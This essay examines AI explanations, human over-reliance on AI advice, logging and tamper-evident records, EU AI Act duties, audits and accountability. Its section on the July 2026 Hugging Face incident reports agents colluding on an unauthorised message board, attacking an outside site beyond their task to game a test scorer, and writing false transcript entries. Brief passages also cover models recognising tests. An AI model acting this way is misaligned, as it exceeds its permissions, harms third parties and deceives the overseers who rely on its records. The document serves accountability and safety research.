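Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 applications, and the officer follows 90% of its recommendations, right and wrong alike. She accepts 72 right recommendations and overrules 2 wrong ones, so she gets 74 applications right. If explanations lead her to follow 95% of both kinds, she gets 76 + 1 = 77 right. Her accuracy has gone up even though she catches fewer errors, but the bank would get 80 right by using the system alone. If she followed 95% of the right recommendations and overruled half of the wrong ones, she would get 86 right.

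Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in most earlier studies that found an improvement, people did better with the AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI alone. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

### Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

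Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could make up for the other's errors. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or a human expert. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

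On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations, including the experts', brought no significant improvement.

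Explanations did change people's behaviour. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better where the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after noticing some of them.

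People's ratings of the AI's assistance were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert's explanations called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but those who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

Other studies had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's predictions tended to help people, but that explaining the predictions did not help further. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report no benefit from explanations in detecting fraud or in matching papers to peer reviewers.

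### When the model itself is readable

A bank that uses a readable model might hope to avoid the problem, since the officer can see the calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same apartments and almost exactly the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. The simplest version of the formula added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a constant.

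People who saw this short formula were the best at predicting the model's outputs. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a model with eight input variables and a hidden formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula could work out why, since the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Yet in three of the four experiments, they corrected such errors less than people who couldn't see it.

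The exception was the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, people shown the formula no longer did significantly worse than the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had distracted people from the apartment. This explanation is plausible, but the participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and a professional valuer might have noticed the unusual combination anyway.

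These results cast doubt on Rudin's claim that a judge can see what is wrong with a short rule list by reading it. A judge may well notice a bad rule when deciding whether the court should use the list, but on a busy day with 40 defendants, she may overlook the one whom the rule fits badly.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. The researchers therefore tried "cognitive forcing", designing the screen to make people think before accepting advice. One design showed the advice only after the participant clicked a button, another only after they made an initial decision, and a third only after a 30-second wait.

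The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it left that ingredient off its list of what was on the plate, so participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph. The table gives the percentage of questions on which they picked the right ingredient to remove:

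| What participants saw | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice and explanation, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who copied it from 64% to 48%. People in the cognitive forcing group still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so cognitive forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Based on the averages in the table, the group got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. A bank would have to decide whether catching more of the system's errors was worth rejecting more of its good advice.

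Every participant who saw advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking do better on the questions the AI got wrong, but had no significant benefit for other people.

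### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain a prediction in ordinary prose, which should be easier to use than a formula. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw its reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

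None of the styles significantly changed accuracy, but the explanations led people to follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones, though this comes from an exploratory analysis. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues for the view that explanations based on rules or input variables typically don't improve decisions. They describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found a written story more convincing than the SHAP output behind it in 93% of cases. The stories also improved people's understanding of the model but didn't affect whether they agreed with its decisions. Marusich and colleagues also cite Danry and colleagues,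 who found that deliberately misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. If so, a company that chose explanations by how convincing customers found them could end up choosing misleading ones.

### Where explanations do help

An engineer looking for faults in a model uses explanations differently from someone deciding a single case. She has time to examine many examples and follow up anything suspicious, such as the snow that LIME highlighted in the wolf pictures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues benefited similarly from a readable model, designing their unusual apartments after seeing how much its formula added for each bathroom.

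Their participants had the same formula but a different task, estimating prices one after another. Bansal and colleagues' participants typically spent about 17 seconds on a review. The highlighted words showed why the AI had called a review positive, but people still had to read the rest to find out whether the AI was right. An explanation is more useful if it gives readers something they can check quickly.

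This may be why explanations sometimes improve decisions too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was unreliable, and another in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI. But Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations led even data scientists to trust machine-learning models too much. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

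The refused applicant has an advantage over the participants in these experiments because she knows her own finances. If the bank's letter cites her debt as the main reason and states the amount, she can check that figure against her own records and challenge a mistake. Even a dull explanation that included the correct figure would help her more than a persuasive one that omitted it. We can learn little about this use from the experiments on reviews, meals and apartments, because nobody in them was challenging a decision about themselves.

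### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of another event she had in mind, called the foil. Explanations are also selective, giving one or two causes out of many, and social, because a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

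The apartment formula meets none of these conditions. A participant might wonder why the price is so high for a one-bedroom apartment. It would help her to know that the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms, but she has to find that in the formula herself. The warning in the fourth experiment pointed out the relevant fact, which fits Miller's account well.

But contrast isn't always enough. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants who saw the evidence for both possible answers were no more accurate than the others.

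A contrastive explanation may work better when it compares the AI's answer with the one the person would have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who recommended exercises. One model made a recommendation, a second predicted what an average person would choose, and a language model explained only the differences between the two. People who received these explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than people who received ordinary, one-sided explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help. Replacing the predicted human choice with a random one seemed to reduce the learning, but the difference was only marginally significant. The study covered only short-term effects.

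There is therefore better evidence that Miller's account describes what people look for in an explanation than that following it improves their decisions. An explanation can be contrastive, brief and well suited to its reader and still support a wrong answer.

The software firm faces this problem if it requires an engineer to approve every deletion. A request to delete ten folders because nobody has changed them since 2023 gives a good reason, and she would probably approve it quickly. The firm could instead ask her to choose the folders herself and then show her only where the agent's list differs from hers, such as an extra folder with a customer's name on it. This would take longer, and she might well find it annoying, so the firm should probably reserve it for deletions that it can't undo.

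## What do logs and process records make visible?

An engineer may approve or reject an AI agent's proposed deletion in a few seconds and not remember it a month later. If her firm kept no record, nobody can find out what she saw, what the agent did or which version of the model it was running. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a question of traceability and notes that nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without the right data.

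With good records, investigators can reconstruct what a system did, on whose instruction and with what permission, often to the second. Records are much weaker evidence of why the system did it. Investigators also have to consider who kept the records and who could have changed them.

### From flight recorders to the "ethical black box"

Air crash investigators had the same problem in the early 1950s, when several Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed and left few clues. David Warren, an Australian scientist who studied the crashes, proposed that airliners carry a recorder that could survive a crash.

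In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and other autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", named after the aircraft recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant parts of its internal state. After an accident, investigators could use the recording to work out what had happened and who was responsible. The name is unrelated to the use of "black box" for models that nobody can read.

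Most AI logs lack some of the protections of a flight recorder. The recorder is sealed, the crew can't rewrite its flight data, and an independent agency usually reads it after a crash. An AI company typically keeps its logs on its own servers, decides what goes into them and reads them itself.

### What should a record hold?

The same kinds of information are useful for the refused loan and the deleted files:

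| Item | Refused loan | Deleted files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | When the model scored the application | When each command ran |
| Version | The model and the cut-off for approval | The model and the firm's standing instructions to it (the system prompt) |
| Input | Income, debts and payment record, as the model received them | The engineer's request and everything the agent read |
| Output | The estimated probability of repayment | Every command the agent proposed |
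| Tool calls | Any request to a credit bureau, with the reply | The commands that ran, with their results |
| Permissions | Who may overrule the model | Which folders the agent may delete |
| Human approvals | The officer who confirmed the refusal | The engineer who approved the deletion, or the rule that made approval unnecessary |
| Data provenance | Where the payment record came from | Where the model and the list of folders came from |

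An agent's input is difficult to record because it changes at every step. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build multi-agent systems at a large technology company. One wanted to be able to check what information an agent has at every moment, because corrupted information could lead to a bad decision. Another wanted an audit log of what information the agents fetched, how they picked their tools, and how they interacted.

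Logging the full input at every step uses up storage quickly, because a language model usually receives the whole conversation again each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 200 steps involves about 20 million tokens of input, of which only 200,000 are new. A firm can save space by storing each piece of text once and having later log entries refer to it.

Many firms won't have logs or process records when they first need them. One of the people Naik and colleagues interviewed said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens, which is too late to record it. Another said that businesses need transparency to trust these systems in the long term, but new customers first want proof that the systems work, so developers have little reason to build transparency in early. The interviews cover only one company, but the same incentive to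 delay probably exists at many others.

### A trace of the deletion

In a trace, every step has its own number and the number of the step that led to it, called its parent. When several agents run at once, their entries are jumbled together in order of time. An investigator can still follow the parent numbers from a command back to the request that started it. This is an invented trace for the deleted files, which belonged to a customer called Harlow:

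| Time | Step | Parent | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:07 | 1 | – | Engineer K. Osei | "Clear old data off the server" |
| 14:02:09 | 2 | 1 | Agent (model 4.1, prompt 17) | List the folders in /archive by date of last change |
| 14:02:10 | 3 | 2 | Server | 46 folders, including /archive/harlow, last changed in March 2023 |
| 14:02:24 | 4 | 3 | Agent (model 4.1, prompt 17) | Delete /archive/harlow and eight other folders |
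| 14:02:24 | 5 | 4 | Permission check | Allowed by rule 12: no approval needed for folders unchanged for two years |
| 14:02:26 | 6 | 5 | Server | Nine folders deleted |

Harlow can learn from this that its folder disappeared at 14:02:26, that Osei's request started the process, and that nobody approved the deletion because rule 12 didn't require approval. The firm's engineers can see which list of folders the agent received, and which model and prompt to use if they rerun it on a copy of the server.

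An engineer can't tell from the trace why the agent treated Harlow's folder as old data, or whether it would do so again. The customer's name was in the list at step 3, but the network may not have used it. If the firm stored the agent's chain of thought, she could read a reason there, though it might not be the real one. She also can't tell whether Osei meant to include customers' folders. Harlow will want to know whether a backup exists, but the trace has no entry about that.

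### Who made rule 12?

An agent's trace won't normally explain the rules the agent was running under. Many software firms keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change with its author and date. If the firm keeps its permission rules there too, the history of rule 12 might show that the head of operations proposed it on 3 June, because engineers were approving about 200 requests a week for old folders, and that a colleague accepted the change eleven minutes later. That history would give Harlow a much better answer than the trace about who allowed the deletion.

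The colleague's acceptance is a form of change approval, where nobody can alter a system alone. Another common control is a release gate, a check that each new version must pass before the firm uses it. The firm could have every version of the agent clear out a test server that contains fake customer files, and keep the results. If a manager wanted to release a version that had failed, the gate could require her to enter her name and reason.

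After a failure, reviewers put the logs in order, look for causes and assign people to fix them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full review of serious misbehaviour by an agent should examine which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

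Records of these controls can make the checking look more thorough than it was. An approval proves that somebody clicked a button, and people often accept a system's recommendation without examining it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs miss many serious failures because they cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while the failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The software firm could also record how long the approver had a request open and whether she looked inside any of the folders, though she might reasonably object to that much surveillance.

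### Tracing data to its source

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and how people processed it. If the refused applicant disputes a late payment, the bank needs to know which lender reported it, and if she disputes the model, the bank also needs to know what data the model was trained on. *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers from the appliedAI Institute, suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier so that developers can reconstruct how they produced a model.

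These identifiers connect a model to its whole training set, but not a single output to the examples that influenced it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications on the subject, explains that training stores what a language model learns in its parameters, without any link back to the original documents. Major developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for likely sources.

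A developer with access to the training data can search it for examples that might explain a model's behavior. Anthropic's auditors did this when they linked Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training examples.

### Could someone have changed the log?

If the software firm might have to pay for Harlow's files, it has a motive to alter the trace. A hash chain makes later alterations detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and with a good function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

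$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the entry, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, and the bars mean joining the two together.

A toy version works the same way. Let each entry's hash be the last two digits of the sum of the entry and three times the previous hash, starting from zero. The entries 12, 40 and 7 then have hashes of 12, 76 and 35. If someone later changes the 40 to 41, the second hash becomes 77 and the third becomes 38. Anyone who kept a copy of the 35 can tell the log has changed, even though the last entry is still 7.

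A hash chain alone offers little protection against the firm that keeps the log, which could change an entry, recompute all the later hashes and end up with a consistent chain. The firm should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, perhaps the customer. That copy would also reveal whether anyone had cut off the end of the log.

A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent had deleted a tenth folder with a tool that didn't write to the log, the trace would still pass every check. Investigators would need a separate record, such as the server's list of deletions, to notice the missing entry. An entry that was false when the system wrote it would also pass these checks.

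Hash chains can also conflict with privacy. The bank's log contains the applicant's income and debts, which the bank shouldn't keep longer than it needs to, but removing them would break the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only its hash in the log. Someone could still discover her income by hashing every plausible figure until one matched, so the bank should combine the data with a long random number before hashing, and later delete both.

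### What must companies in the European Union record?

The EU's AI Act will make logs compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that provides the system to keep any logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the documents that financial law requires. Six months could be too short for some disputes. A job applicant who first suspects discrimination seven months after a rejection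 might find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

Systems that assess people's credit are on the high-risk list, so the bank would have to keep logs. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list, so the Act probably wouldn't require the software firm to keep the trace that Harlow needs.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

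The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record, so the details depend largely on technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC address logging in a draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations or monitoring after sale, and covers storage, protection and privacy. Under the draft, developers would have to keep reassessing which events to log.

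The draft went out for comment in May 2026. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in early June that neither was final. Once the European standard is finished, companies that follow it should be legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until then, they have to judge for themselves which events are worth recording.

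### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Investigators had unusually detailed records of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

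The agents were supposed to work separately, but many had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. When Wijk and colleagues pieced the fragments together, they counted over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

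No single transcript could have shown the scale of this. The investigators matched messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, much as an engineer follows the parent numbers in a trace. They could also identify one agent that sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action took place. They tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. To find out how many transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity because parts of many transcripts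 were missing.

### Why did the agents join in?

Each agent's task was to break into a program through one particular flaw, and the test's designers estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Wijk and colleagues think the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasoning expressed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions to the tasks or in other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help the other agents in 21. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts were the main motive for about 30.

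These figures are much less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. The two main motives also overlap, since an agent could want other agents' transcripts to learn about the scorer. Some agents wrote only that they vaguely hoped to find something useful. All this evidence comes from written reasoning, which can omit what influenced a model.

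There is better evidence that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was not part of their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had often written this explicitly. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then continued on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced such behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

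### False entries and too many pages

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents deliberately created. The transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scoring software, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts.

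All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the entries were already false when they were written. OpenAI would have needed a separate record of the commands, made somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

The copy of the message board could also have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough access to OpenAI's systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents made any important changes, but can't rule it out.

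Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and got well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand. In one case, the model missed a large amount of data for a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. In another, it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

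GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### Who controls the records?

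OpenAI's choice of records shaped what the investigators could find. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample over-represents agents that took part, so it is a poor guide to what the others were doing. Wijk and colleagues raised concerns about completeness, then substantially revised their report after OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

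OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praise its cooperation. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

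A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for these restrictions. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, with legislation to force companies to grant it if necessary.

Harlow is in a weaker position than these investigators because the software firm holds the only copy of the trace. The firm could show its customer the agent's command at step 4 and leave out the history of rule 12.

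## What does accountability to other people add?

A software firm that has lost a customer's files can choose which of its records to show the customer. A judge or regulator can override that choice and may also make the firm pay.

Companies still choose most of what outsiders learn about their AI systems. Outsiders who could insist on disclosure have got information that was more useful to the people affected, but it has often taken years.

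### Two meanings of social transparency

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "social transparency" in AI for giving a system's users a short history of who did what, when and why alongside its output. For example, next to a low credit score, a loan officer might read that a colleague overruled the model for a similar applicant in March because the applicant had just started a better-paid job. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that such notes can accompany any model, including a black box.

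Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people who use AI or work with it professionally. They discussed an imaginary system that suggests a price to a salesperson and shows notes about what other people had done. From the interviews, the researchers developed a framework of possible effects on technical understanding, decisions and the organisation. They concluded that the notes could help people judge how far to trust the AI, make better decisions and act together.

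Those are reasonable hopes, but the study didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved. In experiments on explanations, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurate their decisions were, and the same could be true here. A colleague's note might also be wrong, and the loan officer might copy the mistake.

The refused applicant wouldn't see the notes anyway. She needs something closer to accountability as Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a board of directors. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

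A bank that publishes a long report on its lending model has explained itself, but if nobody can question the report or penalise the bank, it isn't accountable in Bovens's sense. The main ways of making AI companies answer to others vary a lot by this standard:

| Mechanism | Can outsiders insist on information? | What might the company face? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card | Only if a law requires one | Bad publicity |
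| Transparency index | No | A low score |
| Outside audit | Depends on the contract or law | Depends on who gets the report |
| Regulator | Yes, within its legal powers | Orders and fines |
| Whistleblower | No, but an insider may already have it | Whatever the recipient can impose |
| Lawsuit | Yes, if the judge finds it relevant | Damages |
| Right to an explanation | Yes, about one's own case | A complaint or a lawsuit |

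### What companies publish about themselves

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, a short document describing its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The system cards that now accompany frontier models are much longer and focus on tests of abilities and safety. Companies use such publications to disclose embarrassing facts. For example, OpenAI acknowledged on the day it released GPT-6 Astra that the model had become harder to monitor.

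But the developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of prompts, and its developer tries five different sets of 20 prompts. The chance that a given set produces no misbehaviour is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{20})^5 \approx 48\%$$

The developer could then publish that one perfect result without saying anything false. Readers wouldn't realise that it meant very little unless they knew about the other four sets.

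In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much developers disclose about their main models. They scored each company out of 100, using 100 indicators such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
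| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Most had published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

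The 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. These four averaged about 22, while the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall.

Scores also rose in 2024 because the team asked companies to send in reports instead of relying on what they had already published, and the companies used the reports to disclose new information. In 2025, the team had to collect the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting.

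Still, some companies have clearly become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford University (2025) also reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new indicators alone don't seem enough to explain such large drops.

The 2025 index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an especially bad score but have little reason to aim for a good one. If so, publishing rankings can shame the worst companies into disclosing more but probably won't improve the others much.

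### What can an auditor conclude?

An auditor checks a system or its developer against stated criteria and reports the result. Her access limits what she can conclude, as Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

With query access, she can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. To test the bank's model, she could submit 5,000 pairs of applications differing only in the applicant's sex. If the model approved the man and refused the woman in 200 pairs, she would have proved that it treats some women worse than men with otherwise identical applications. If both applications in every pair got the same result, she couldn't rule out discrimination, because the model might use something correlated with sex, such as years spent out of work, and so refuse more women in practice.

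It is also hard to rule out rare failures this way. If *n* random tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate *p* is below the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose she gives the coding agent 3,000 tasks and it never deletes the wrong folder. It might still make that mistake once in every 1,000 tasks on average. If customers gave it 50,000 tasks a day, that would mean about 50 wrong deletions a day.

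That calculation assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running, which American regulators made public in 2015. A language model may recognise a test even if nobody programmed it to, and researchers can sometimes detect this in its activations when it doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

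An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for such signs. She can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is much faster than guessing. And she can train a copy of the model further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. But the model's weights contain no record of who approved its release or what warnings that person had received.

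She needs access to the company's documents and staff for that. She could then learn that the software firm's own engineers had seen the agent delete customer folders in a trial, or that a manager had ended the testing early. She could also ask about tests left out of the system card. The company may still withhold the most damaging document or tell its employees what to say. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they had the raw transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had led to the behaviour.

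### Who chooses the auditor?

A company that pays its own auditor can hire a different one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have long had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and limited the other services these auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

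The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no comparable arrangement. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and put a board committee in charge.

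The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The auditors will report to each company's board committee, so the people who are told about problems will also have a duty to protect the company's interests.

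Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still a good one, because an auditor held to an outside standard can more easily refuse a client who wants a weak one.

White House officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then, they also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. Missing these deadlines would embarrass a company, but the accord provides no legal penalty.

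Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could talk to staff every day and hear about problems before a release, which is better access than most auditors get. But these are only pledges, and the companies could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

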